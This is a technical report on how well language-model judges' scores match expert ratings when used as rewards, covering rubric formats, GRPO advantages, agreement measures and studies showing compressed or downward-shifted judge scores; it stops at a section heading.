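# Calibration of partial-credit and ordinal scores from language-model judges

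## How a judge's score becomes a reward, and how its calibration is measured

A language-model judge is a language model that developers prompt or train to score another model's responses. Developers use judges to compare systems on open-ended tasks and to train them. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes responses to a prompt. Each response receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make responses like the high-reward ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, a script can often supply the reward by comparing the answer with a key or by running tests. Most medical advice, legal analysis and essays have no answer key, so the judge's score can serve as the reward instead.

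A judge's score should match the one a competent human expert would have given. A judge can fail by preferring the wrong response, or by ranking responses as experts would but giving them different scores. Its scores may be higher or lower than the experts' on average (an offset), or they may bunch together, so that a one-point difference between experts' scores shrinks to less than a point (compression). These errors may depend partly on whether developers ask the judge for one number for the whole response, a yes or no on each item in a list of requirements, or a graded mark on each item. Which of these formats gives a reward that matches expert judgement?

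### One answer in three formats

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small model on roughly 20,000 medical questions, using a judge's scores as rewards. In one question, a 50-year-old man who weighs 65 kg has severe metabolic acidosis (too much acid in the blood), with a base deficit of 40 mEq/L. How much sodium bicarbonate should he receive in the first four hours? In the reference answer, the full requirement is 780 mEq, but the recommended starting dose is about 150 mEq. A language model used the question and reference answer to write a rubric, a list of criteria that an answer should meet, each with a weight.

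During training the policy, a model called Qwen2.5-7B, writes 16 responses to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judges them. Suppose that one of the 16 reads: "The requirement is base deficit × weight × 0.3, so 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq. Give only part of this at first, about 150 mEq over four hours." (This answer is an invention for the sake of the example.)

The simplest approach is to ask the judge for a holistic score, a single number from 1 to 10 for the whole response. In one version of the prompt, the judge sees only the question, the response, and a note that 1 means very poor and 10 means excellent. The prompt does not describe intermediate scores such as 4 or 7. In another version, the judge also sees the rubric, but it decides how to weigh the criteria and still returns a single number. Gunjal and colleagues rescale the score to between 0 and 1. If the rescaling maps 1 to 0 and 10 to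 1, a score of 7 becomes a reward of 0.67.

The alternative is to judge each criterion separately and add up the results:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $w_j$ the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ the judge's mark on it, which is 1 or 0 for yes/no criteria. Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable between prompts whose rubrics differ in length. For training, Gunjal and colleagues set the weights by hand for each category of criterion: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional, and 0.9 for pitfalls, which they word positively so that a response earns the weight by avoiding the fault. The table applies those weights to illustrative marks for the bicarbonate answer, once with yes/no marks and once with marks of 0, 0.5 or 1.

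| Criterion (shortened) | Weight | Yes/no mark | Graded mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula base deficit × weight × 0.3 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Explains that treatment starts with a partial correction, to avoid overcorrecting | 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Shows the steps that lead to 780 mEq | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Interprets the base deficit as a sign of severe acidosis | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
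| Uses the patient's weight and his pH, PCO2 and HCO3 values | 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mentions the risks of rapid overcorrection | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward | 5.3 in total | 2.7 / 5.3 = 0.51 | 3.4 / 5.3 = 0.64 |

The answer recommends a partial dose without giving the reason, and it uses the patient's weight but none of his blood values. A yes/no judge has to score each of these half-successes as a yes or a no, and here it scores both as no, while a partial-credit judge gives each one half credit. The reward differs by 0.13 between the two columns, although the judge's assessment of the answer is the same in both.

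Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, order rubrics by how finely they divide the judgement. Holistic rubrics give one overall verdict, analytic rubrics score several dimensions independently, and atomic rubrics reduce each criterion to a proposition that is true or false of the response. Graded criteria fall between analytic and atomic rubrics because they can be as narrow as atomic criteria but still allow partial credit. The number of degrees also varies. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compares marking a criterion true or false with scoring a single criterion as an integer from 0 to 10, where 1 to 9 mean it is partially satisfied.

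Some rubrics mix the formats. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 17,688 criteria for the care of patients with nasopharyngeal cancer. Criteria on clinical decisions, use of evidence and the patient's current state are graded as met, partial, error or omission, with partial available only for items that allow it. Criteria on safety and unsupported claims are graded as met or not met. Having separate grades for error and omission distinguishes a wrong decision from a missing one, while a plain zero would cover both.

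The weighted sum works for all of these variants. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) write it with a criterion score of unspecified form instead of a yes/no mark. They describe binary checklists as easy to add up but coarse, and descriptions of several performance levels as a compromise between telling responses apart and keeping scores calibrated. Whether judges use those levels as experts do has to be tested.

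### From reward to training signal

A reward of 0.51 is a good result if the other 15 responses earned about 0.3 and a poor one if they earned 0.8. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the training algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and that Gunjal and colleagues use, therefore compares each response with the others to the same prompt. For $G$ responses with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

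$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If the 16 rewards average 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.12, the bicarbonate answer has an advantage of (0.51 − 0.45) / 0.12 = 0.5. Every token in the answer receives that advantage. Training raises the probability of those tokens if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative, while a clipping rule and a penalty for drifting from a reference model limit the change. The group mean is the baseline, whereas the older algorithm PPO trains a separate network to estimate one. Adding a constant to every score in the group doesn't change the advantages, because subtracting the mean cancels it.

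Dividing by the standard deviation can greatly magnify small differences between rewards. Suppose 15 of the 16 responses earn 0.70 and one earns 0.71. The standard deviation is so small that the higher-scoring response gets an advantage of almost 4, the same as if it had led by half the scale. If all 16 rewards are equal, the formula divides zero by zero. *OR Else* (2026) gives a version that sets a minimum value for the denominator. With a minimum of 0.05, the lead of 0.01 yields an advantage of about 0.2, and identical rewards yield advantages of zero, so the policy learns nothing about which response was better. How often a score format produces ties and near-ties therefore affects training, regardless of whether its scores are right on average.

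### Two meanings of calibration

A judge's scores are calibrated to experts when a 6 from the judge means the same as a 6 from the experts. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) reports that a jury of three language models scored hospital diagnoses more strictly than panels of human experts did. The researchers used 330 expert-panel evaluations to fit a separate mapping from each juror's scores to the panels' scores with isotonic regression, which fits a curve of any shape that never falls as the juror's score rises. After this adjustment, the gap between the best and worst diagnosing models shrank from 29% to 13%, so a strict judge is not necessarily strict by the same amount in every case.

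Calibration can also refer to the probabilities that some judges return for whether a response meets a criterion. These are calibrated if, for example, human raters find the criterion met in about 80% of the cases where the judge outputs 0.8. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied classifier-like judges that output only probabilities over the permitted answers. They found that one of these models, Jev, gave calibrated probabilities on two sets of yes/no criteria, one for chemistry answers and one for health advice from chatbots.

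The same requirement applies to probabilities over the levels of an ordinal scale, where the levels are ordered but not necessarily evenly spaced. In *CORDIAL*, Wang, Wang and Halgamuge (2026) had language models predict star ratings from product reviews and sentiment ratings from video transcripts. The probability on the most likely level averaged between 0.92 and 0.96, but their main model's top choice was right for 66 to 75% of the reviews, depending on the product category, and for 32% of the transcripts. Although the task was not grading model answers, the results show both kinds of miscalibration together, because the model was overconfident and its errors leaned in a consistent direction. Wang and colleagues therefore use separate parameters to correct confidence and position on the scale. They correct position with an offset that shifts the scores and a gain that stretches or contracts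 them.

Neither kind of calibration guarantees the other. If a judge gives every criterion a probability of 0.6 and 60% of the criteria are met, its probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but it cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. When the reward is a grade, the relevant measure is how well the judge's grades match experts' grades.

### Measuring agreement with experts

Suppose experts score five responses 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 10, and a judge scores the same responses 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. In the table below, $x$ denotes the experts' scores, $y$ the judge's scores, a bar a mean, $\sigma^2$ a variance and $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance. The means, variances and covariance are all calculated by dividing by the number of responses.

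| Measure | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | $\bar{y}-\bar{x}$ | +1 |
| Slope of judge on expert | $\sigma_{xy}/\sigma_x^2$ | 0.5 |
| Pearson correlation | $\sigma_{xy}/(\sigma_x\sigma_y)$ | 1 |
| Spearman correlation | Pearson correlation of the ranks | 1 |
| Exact agreement | share of responses with $y=x$ | 1 in 5 |
| Within-one agreement | share with $y$ at most one point from $x$ | 3 in 5 |
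| Mean absolute error | mean distance between $y$ and $x$ | 1.4 |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | $1-D_o/D_e$ (see below) | 0.73 |
| Lin's concordance coefficient | $2\sigma_{xy}/\left(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+(\bar{x}-\bar{y})^2\right)$ | 0.73 |

Spearman correlation measures how closely the judge and the experts agree on the order of the responses. Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line, and it equals 1 for any rising line, whatever its slope or starting point. Neither reflects this judge's generosity towards the worst response, which gets 4 where the experts gave 1. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 as its first test of a judge, and the judge in the example passes easily. Its next test is Cohen's kappa, $\kappa=(P_o-P_e)/(1-P_e)$, which corrects exact agreement for chance. Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and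 $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. In the example, kappa is (0.20 − 0.08) / 0.92, or 0.13.

Plain kappa counts an 8 in place of a 9 as a complete miss, just like a 2. Quadratic-weighted kappa instead weights each disagreement by the square of the difference between the scores. $D_o$ is the mean squared difference between the paired scores, here 3. $D_e$ is what that mean would be if the judge's scores were randomly reassigned among the responses, here 11. Quadratic-weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 3/11, or 0.73. Lin's coefficient is also 8/11, and the two are always equal when the variances are computed by dividing by the number of responses. Both measure absolute agreement, the extent to which judge and experts give the same response the same score, and an offset, compression or disorder lowers both. Identifying which of these lowered the value to 0.73 also requires the offset, the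 slope and a correlation.

Measures that count matches with human ratings reward a judge for guessing the most common score. Rao and Callison-Burch found that giving every assistant reply in the HelpSteer2 dataset the same score would match 60.0% of the human ratings exactly. The three low-priced language models they tested as judges matched between 39.2% and 54.6%.

Within-one agreement is even more lenient. *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (2026) compares GPT-5's correctness scores with 40 manual labels of correct, partially correct or incorrect, leaving out the uncertain cases. Pearson correlation was 0.721, Spearman 0.752, mean absolute error 0.168 and quadratic-weighted kappa 0.702. Agreement within half a point was the highest figure, at 0.875. If the three labels are scored 0, 0.5 and 1, as the cut-offs of 0.25 and 0.75 suggest,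 a judge that always answered 0.5 would get 1.0 on that measure.

In a larger study, *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had language models score 597 clock drawings from a cognitive screening test on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-5 came within one point of the human score on 92% of the drawings, about the same as a vision model trained for the task (91%). But it gave a 5 to only 22% of the drawings that deserved one, and most of the others got a 4. Errors towards the middle of a short scale are nearly always one point, so within-one agreement counts nearly all of them as agreement. The slope showed the problem only faintly, with GPT-5's 0.049 lower than the vision model's (95% interval 0.002 to 0.096). Accuracy at each level of the scale showed it far more clearly than any single summary figure.

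Disagreement among human raters makes all these numbers harder to interpret. On ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by language learners, Rao and Callison-Burch found that an individual rater matched the rounded average of the other raters only 51.4% of the time. A judge with 50% exact agreement on those essays therefore does about as well as a human rater, but 50% would be poor on a task where experts nearly always agree.

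Which errors matter also depends on how the score is used. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, reports correlations, mean absolute error, and Cohen's kappa for pass/fail decisions. It includes kappa because a judge can correlate well with the human graders and still disagree with them at the pass mark. For example, with a pass mark of 5, the experts fail two of the five responses above and the judge fails one.

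## Compressed scales, shifted scores and unused levels

GPT-5's scores for clock drawings show how compression affects each level of a scale. They rarely differed from the human score by more than a point. In the test, a patient draws a clock face with the hands at ten past eleven, and the drawing scores 0 if it is not recognisable as a clock and 5 if it is accurate. Zhang and colleagues took 597 drawings from a long-running survey of Medicare beneficiaries aged 65 and over, choosing 100 at each level except level 0, which had only 97. Four language models (GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet) scored the drawings using a short description of each level and no scored examples. For comparison, the researchers trained image classifiers on other human-scored drawings from the survey.

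The best classifier, ViT-Ordinal, differed from the human score by 0.52 points on average, GPT-5 by 0.67, and the other language models by 0.75 to 0.87. Many of GPT-5's errors were at the two ends of the scale. It marked most of the best drawings down to a 4 and gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings with a human score of 0. GPT-5 scored 34.0% of the drawings closer to the centre of the scale than the human score, compared with 25.6% for ViT-Ordinal.

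That comparison is weaker than it looks. The percentages are shares of all 597 drawings, not of each model's errors, so a more accurate model will tend to have a lower figure whatever the direction of its errors. Also, a drawing worth 0 or 5 can only be misjudged towards the middle of the scale, and a third of the sample sits at those two levels. The slopes point the same way as the percentages but barely differ from one another.

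Zhang and colleagues argue that GPT-5 can recognise an excellent drawing but withholds the top mark, because it gave 26 of the 100 drawings worth 4 a score of 5. However, it gave 22% of the drawings worth 5 that score, which suggests that it cannot tell the two levels apart. A judge with that problem would under-mark the best drawings even without any aversion to the top mark. The argument works better at the bottom of the scale. GPT-5 gave 35% of the drawings worth 0 a score of 0, compared with only 2% of those worth 1, so it could separate the two levels but reserved 0 for worse drawings than the human raters did.

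The other language models compressed the top of the scale more. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 5 to only 3 of the 100 drawings that deserved one. In screening, a score of 3 or below counts as a sign of impairment, so this compression caused many false alarms. Of the drawings that human raters had scored 4 or 5, Gemini placed only 28% above the cut-off, compared with 81% for GPT-5 and 85% for ViT-Ordinal.

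Zhang and colleagues tested whether the models simply didn't know what a 5 looks like by adding 30 scored drawings to GPT-5's prompt, five for each level. GPT-5 then gave a 5 to 52% of the drawings that deserved one, up from 22%, but the share of deserved 0s it gave rose only from 35% to 41%. They also presented the task as a judgement of image quality, to check whether medical vocabulary was making the model cautious, and the share of deserved 5s fell to 5%. GPT-5's errors again leaned towards the centre of the scale on 386 drawings from a Thai clinical population.

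### Nine panels and a downward shift

The clock scores were too high at one end and too low at the other. By contrast, most of the errors on graded criteria are in the same direction in the largest comparison of judges on rubric criteria covered in this report. Rao and Callison-Burch gave judges 5,003 response-criterion pairs from seven public benchmarks with human ratings. The pairs form nine panels, seven of which use mainly ordinal scales. The judges were three low-priced language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) and two classifier-like judges, Jev and Perplexity's Decider. All of them read the same criterion texts, with no examples.

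The table gives each judge's offset on the ordinal panels, in levels of the scale. The human score is the average of the raters' levels, rounded to the nearest level, except on HelpSteer2, which publishes a single score for each attribute.

| Panel | Levels | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek | Jev | Decider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIPSE (learners' essays) | 5 | −1.28 | −0.77 | −1.16 | −1.25 | −0.46 |
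| FED-Turn (single chatbot turns) | 3 | −0.23 | −0.15 | −0.18 | −0.37 | −0.49 |
| FED-Dialogue (whole chatbot dialogues) | 3 | −0.55 | −0.35 | −0.52 | −0.56 | −0.64 |
| HelpSteer2 (assistant replies) | 5 | −0.48 | −0.26 | −0.39 | −0.33 | +0.09 |
| LFQA (long answers to questions) | 3 or 4 | −0.18 | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.18 | +0.14 |
| USR-TC (replies in fact-based chat) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.00 | +0.16 | 0.00 | +0.09 |
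| USR-PC (replies in persona-based chat) | 3 | −0.27 | −0.39 | −0.33 | −0.36 | −0.39 |

Jev and the three language models gave lower scores than the raters on six of the seven panels. Scores on the same six panels stayed below the raters' when the language models judged a whole rubric at once, when they reasoned at high effort, and when a higher-priced model from each vendor replaced them. The Decider gave lower scores than the raters on only four panels.

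The offsets account for much of the judges' disagreement with the raters. Rao and Callison-Burch compared the judges' exact agreement with that of an individual rater on each of 31 criteria. Jev and the language models fell more than 15 percentage points short on 12 criteria, and on 11 of those their average offset was more than half a level below zero. On the 15 criteria where the average offset was within 0.3 levels of zero, the shortfall was never more than 6 points. This link is partly automatic, because any offset reduces exact agreement.

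A small negative offset on a three-level scale is weak evidence of severity, because if most responses deserve the top level, a judge can only err on those responses by scoring them too low. The essays provide a better test, because their scale has five levels and the raters placed most essays in the middle.

ELLIPSE contains essays by English learners in grades 8 to 12. Two trained raters scored each essay from 1 to 5 on six traits, including grammar, vocabulary and cohesion. The sample has 258 essays, so each judge gave 1,548 scores. Of the rounded human scores, 36.3% were 4 or 5. Jev and the three language models each gave a 4 or 5 at most 4.2% of the time, and the Decider did so 10.7% of the time. Where the raters gave a 3, 4 or 5, Jev's most common score was 2.

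At the bottom of the scale, these judges gave a score that the raters almost never gave. The rounded human score was 1 in a single case out of 1,548, while Gemini gave a 1 in 30 cases and Luna in 376. On grammar alone, Luna gave a 1 to 192 of the 258 essays. Luna's whole range had shifted down, which left the upper levels nearly empty and crowded essays at the bottom. A judge that only avoided extremes would not give so many 1s.

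The judges' scores were also compressed, rising by between 0.29 and 0.44 of a level for each extra level in the human score. Jev's offset therefore widened from −1.02 among the essays with the lowest overall scores to −1.63 among those with the highest, and Gemini's widened from −0.59 to −1.09.

Adding one level to every score removes most of the shift without changing the slope, except that scores already at the top can't rise. This raised Jev's exact agreement with the human score from 13.4% to 50.4%, about as high as an individual rater's. Rao and Callison-Burch chose the size of the shift using the same essays they tested it on, so 50.4% is a best case. The gain still shows that on ELLIPSE the shift lowered Jev's exact agreement far more than the narrowing did.

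### How rounding changes the offset

Part of the shift comes from rounding the raters' average score. When two raters give an essay a 2 and a 3, the average is 2.5, and the rule in the nine-panel study rounds it up to 3. Rounding up adds half a level to 46.8% of the ELLIPSE scores, which raises the average human score by 0.23 levels and lowers every judge's offset by the same amount.

The table shows the ELLIPSE offsets when the half-way scores are left alone or rounded down. For the three language models, the last column is the first column plus 0.47, the difference between the two rounding rules.

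| Judge | Halves rounded up | No rounding | Halves rounded down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider | −0.46 | −0.23 | +0.004 |
| Gemini | −0.77 | −0.54 | −0.30 |
| DeepSeek | −1.16 | −0.93 | −0.69 |
| Luna | −1.28 | −1.04 | −0.81 |

The Decider appears either half a level too strict or not strict at all, depending on how the raters' average score is rounded. For the language models, the rounding rule changes the size of the offset but not its direction. The unrounded average is the fairest target because it adds nothing to the raters' scores, and the Decider scores about a quarter of a level below it.

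Rounding also inflates the gap at the top of the scale. An essay with ratings of 3 and 4 counts as a 4, so levels 4 and 5 make up 36.3% of the rounded scores but only 25.4% of the individual ratings. The individual ratings are the better comparison for a judge, which gives one rating at a time. The language models' share is still far lower, at 4.2% or less.

### Judges that avoid the middle

Compression is common, but some judges spread their scores too widely. In *Autorubric*, an earlier paper on software for rubric-based judging, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested Gemini-3-Flash on CHARM-100, a set of 100 short chatbot conversations. Four of the six criteria are ordinal: satisfaction, helpfulness, naturalness and specificity. On these, the judge matched the reference score exactly in 38 to 58% of cases and came within one level in 85 to 93%. Its scores clustered towards the ends of the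 scales, the opposite of GPT-5's pattern with the clocks. It was also generous, with a bias of +0.170 in the overall score, normalised to run from 0 to 1.

A language model, not experts, wrote the conversations and reference scores in CHARM-100. The design deliberately spreads the scores across the levels and combines faults with strengths, such as a wrong fact in natural prose. A second round of annotation covered 50 of the conversations and agreed with the reference scores with an average kappa of 0.69. The CHARM-100 result shows that a judge can avoid the middle levels, but it is unclear whether human raters would have used them more.

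FED-Turn, one of the panels in the later study, shows the same pattern when the judges are compared with human raters. Its ordinal criteria rate whether a chatbot's reply has some quality as "No", "Somewhat" or "Yes". Individual human raters gave "Somewhat" in 26.5% of their ratings. DeepSeek gave it for 10.3% of the pairs, Gemini for 13.5% and Luna for 24.6%.

How often a judge uses the middle of a scale can depend on the format of the question. When Jev had to choose one of the three answers, it picked the middle one, "Somewhat", 11.2% of the time. Jev also has a mode that rates each level's description separately and returns the expected level, which the researchers round. In that mode, its share of "Somewhat" rose to 29.1%, and its exact agreement with the human score rose from 56.2% to 66.7%.

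A judge can also leave a level unused on one criterion but use it on another. HelpSteer2 has a five-level criterion for how complex a reply is, and human annotators put 10 of the 90 sampled replies at level 4. In 450 attempts, Jev in its two modes and the three language models never gave a 4 or a 5 for complexity. On coherence, another HelpSteer2 criterion, they gave the top level to some replies that the annotators had placed one level lower.

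### Why noise alone compresses scores

A judge does not need to be timid to give compressed scores. Suppose that responses have a true quality $q$ with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_q^2$. The judge does not observe $q$ directly. It forms an impression $s = q + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is noise that averages zero, has variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ and is unrelated to quality. If the judge reports its impression unchanged, its scores vary more than true quality does. To minimise its mean squared error, it should instead report

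$$\hat{q} = \mu + k\,(s-\mu), \qquad k=\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

The factor $k$ is the share of the variance in impressions that reflects real differences in quality. With no noise, $k$ is 1 and the judge reports what it sees. With a great deal of noise, $k$ is close to 0 and the judge gives nearly everything the average score. (This is the best rule that uses a straight line. If quality and noise both follow a normal distribution, it is the best rule of any kind.)

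If the mean is 5 and $k$ is 0.5, the judge gives responses truly worth 9 an average score of 5 + 0.5 × (9 − 5) = 7, even though its average impression of them is 9. These responses lose two points, and responses worth 1 gain two. Anyone who plots the judge's scores against true quality will see a line with a slope of 0.5 and conclude that the judge compresses the scale.

The responses that the judge scored 7 are the ones that looked like a 9. Some really are that good, but many are more ordinary responses that happened to look better than they were, because ordinary responses are more common. The average quality of the whole group is 7, which matches the judge's score. Plotting true quality against the judge's scores gives a slope of 1.

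Both slopes are correct, but they measure different things. The slope of judge on expert is the average rise in the judge's score when the expert score is one point higher, so it describes how the judge scores good and bad responses. The slope of expert on judge is the average rise in the expert score when the judge's score is one point higher, so it describes how literally a user can take the judge's score. The product of the two slopes equals the square of the Pearson correlation. In the example, the product is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the correlation is 0.71. The slopes cannot both equal 1 unless the correlation is perfect.

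Stretching the scores to remove the compression would make them less accurate here. Doubling each score's distance from 5 would bring the average for responses that deserve a 9 back up to 9, but it would also restore the judge's raw impressions, noise included. If quality and noise both have a variance of 4, the mean squared error would double from 2 to 4. Compressed scores need stretching only if the slope from regressing expert scores on judge scores is above 1.

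Experts' scores are noisy too, which further flattens the slope of judge scores on expert scores. On ELLIPSE, the slope of one rater's scores on the other's is only 0.50, although neither rater compresses the scale relative to the other. Rao and Callison-Burch warn against using this figure to argue that a judge with a slope of 0.44 does nearly as well as a person, because the judges' scores are compared with the average of two raters' scores, which is less noisy than a single rating.

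If the two raters' errors are independent and equally large, a slope of 0.50 means that half the variance of a single rating is noise. Averaging two ratings halves the noise variance, so the share of real variance in the average is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or 0.67. Ignoring rounding, a third rater of the same quality would show a slope of about 0.67 against that average. The judges' slopes of 0.29 to 0.44 are well below this, so noise in the raters' scores explains only part of the flattening.

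Jev's slope on the human scores is 0.37, and its rank correlation with the raters' average is 0.48. If its Pearson correlation is about the same, the slope in the other direction, of the raters' scores on Jev's, is 0.48² / 0.37, or roughly 0.6. Essays that Jev places one level apart would then differ by about 0.6 of a level in the raters' scores. Although Jev's scores vary less than the raters' do, they still vary too much for a judge this noisy. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from separate traits, but it suggests that stretching Jev's essay scores would make them worse, even after correcting the shift.

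How serious compression looks also depends on the mix of responses in the sample. In the clock study, only 97 of the roughly 12,700 test images, less than 1%, were worth 0. A judge of the whole survey would nearly always be right to score a doubtful drawing above 0. In the balanced sample, where 16% are worth 0, the same habit looks like a serious fault. Zhang and colleagues doubt that imbalance is the full explanation, because the language models had not been exposed to the survey's distribution and the compression persisted when the prompt included equal numbers of examples at each level. A model might still start with a general prior that most drawings of clocks look like clocks.

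### Rating conventions, top marks and prompts

Noise can narrow a judge's range of scores, but it does not by itself explain a large shift. Random errors in the raters' scores would make the judge's scores appear too high about as often as too low, but 99.5% of Jev's errors on ELLIPSE were underestimates.

Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters were applying conventions missing from the criterion text. ELLIPSE raters trained on essays by learners, so they knew how many errors such essays usually contain. The judges had only the level descriptions. For grammar, these run from errors "throughout" to "many", "some", "minimal" and "few or no", with a note that level 5 means native-like facility. By the standard of native writing, most learners' essays have many errors. On grammar, Jev and the three language models matched the human score in 0.4 to 19.0% of cases, against 50.4% for an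 individual rater. On cohesion, where the descriptions mention features a reader can point to, such as transitional words, they matched it in 35.8 to 44.6% of cases, against 45.3% for a rater.

In a second case, the USR-TC and USR-PC panels use the same three-level description of an engaging reply. On USR-PC, where raters gave the top level in 59.4% of their ratings, Jev and the language models scored 0.73 to 1.03 levels too low. On USR-TC, where raters gave it in 34.7%, they scored only 0.01 to 0.31 levels too low. This may be because the raters compared each reply with the others in its collection, which a judge reading one reply at a time cannot do.

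Raters sometimes depart from the rubric's wording. In LFQA, the highest level for factuality requires an answer to be entirely accurate, but two of three raters gave it to an answer stating that an SD card needs no power supply. All three language models placed the answer two levels lower and identified that claim as false. A negative offset on such a criterion reflects the raters' leniency as much as the judge's severity, and training a judge to remove it would teach the judge to overlook factual errors.

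The Decider is the main evidence against this account. It read the same text about the essays, without examples, and one of its modes matched the human score in 51.0% of cases, almost as often as an individual rater. Its published list of training data doesn't mention ELLIPSE. Rao and Callison-Burch also inferred the missing conventions from the judges' errors, so they could not use the same errors to test those conventions. A proper test would give the judges sample essays for each level, or give untrained people only the criterion text and see whether they are as strict as the judges, but Rao and Callison-Burch ran neither experiment.

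A general reluctance to give top marks would also produce negative offsets, especially where raters use the top level often. The USR result fits this explanation and the one about conventions equally well. Zhang and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that language models may learn this reluctance from training on the preferences of human annotators, who tend to avoid extreme ratings. Reluctance to give top marks does not explain why Luna gave so many essays a 1, and not all judges show it. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that DeepSeek-V3 gave the maximum score of 5 to more than half the responses it judged, while GPT-4o and Mistral Small favoured 4. Direct scores can also cluster at a single middle level, which produces many ties, and a judge can be too generous to weak mathematical proofs.

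Li and colleagues also measured how much the prompt's layout affects scores. Five judges scored responses from four benchmarks on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers then listed the levels from 5 down to 1 or in random order, or replaced the numbers with letter grades or Roman numerals, and left everything else unchanged. GPT-4o changed 16 to 28% of its scores, depending on the benchmark and the alteration, usually by one level. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, changed up to 46%. Qwen3-32B changed the most, 52%, when the scale used Roman numerals.

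Some of these changes may not come from the layout, because judges can also change their scores when the prompt stays the same. In the nine-panel study, GPT-5.6 Luna gave a different score on 11 of 82 pairs when the researchers ran the same request twice, although that study used a higher-randomness setting than Li and colleagues did. For most judges, the scores of individual responses moved up or down between layouts, but the overall share of each score from 1 to 5 stayed much the same. Qwen3-8B was the exception. On BiGGen Bench, the largest of the four benchmarks, GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores was 0.57 with the standard layout and between 0.56 and 0.59 with the others.

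Layout therefore adds noise more than it shifts scores, and that noise can contribute to compression. Layout is unlikely to have caused the negative offsets in the nine-panel study, because the software shuffled the order of the levels for the language models. Jev, which always saw the levels in order and never received the software's instructions, also had negative offsets.

Scored examples in the prompt have a stronger effect than layout. When Li and colleagues added a reference answer with a score between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen models tended to give the response a similar score. A reference answer worth 5 changed 35 to 49% of all scores, more than most layout changes did, but it did not pull scores towards 5 in the same way. It also gave some of the highest correlations with human scores. Examples also affected the scores for the clock drawings. In Rao and Callison-Burch's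 *Autorubric*, however, removing three scored examples from the prompt changed exact agreement on CHARM-100 by less than 3 percentage points for each of three judges, and raised it for one of them.

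## Judges that rank like experts but score differently

A judge whose scale is shifted or compressed can still put responses in the right order, so validating it with a correlation alone won't reveal that its scores differ from the experts'.

In *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations*, Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 write advice for rice farmers from an analysis of yields on 28 Japanese fields. The model then revised its advice ten times, producing 11 versions. Twelve crop scientists and 14 language models scored every version from 1 to 7 on seven criteria, without knowing which round it came from. The table compares the two panels' average scores across the 11 versions.

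| Criterion | Offset | Pearson | Spearman | Lin's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop science credibility | +2.08 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| Specificity | +1.63 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| Contextual relevance | +1.42 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Practicality | +2.06 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| Cost consideration | +1.53 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Conciseness | +1.62 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Clarity | +2.27 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
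| Average of the seven | +1.80 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.12 |

The judges scored every criterion too high, by 1.42 to 2.27 points. Lin's coefficient is the Pearson correlation multiplied by a penalty factor, which equals 1 when both sets of scores have the same mean and spread. The factor shrinks as the offset grows relative to the spread of the scores. It is 0.30 for credibility but 0.05 for clarity, although the two offsets are similar, because the judges gave all 11 versions similarly high scores for clarity.

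The gap between the crop scientists' scores and the language models' scores grew as the revisions went on, although Yamaguchi and colleagues describe it as a large constant shift. Between the original advice and the final version, ten revisions later, the scientists' average score fell from 3.68 to 2.64 while the language models' rose from 4.78 to 5.18, so the gap widened from 1.10 to 2.54. Both panels rated a version from round 3 or 4 as the best. The Spearman correlation for the average score is 0.76, but with only 11 versions to rank, its 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.94.

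### A judge that exaggerates the difference

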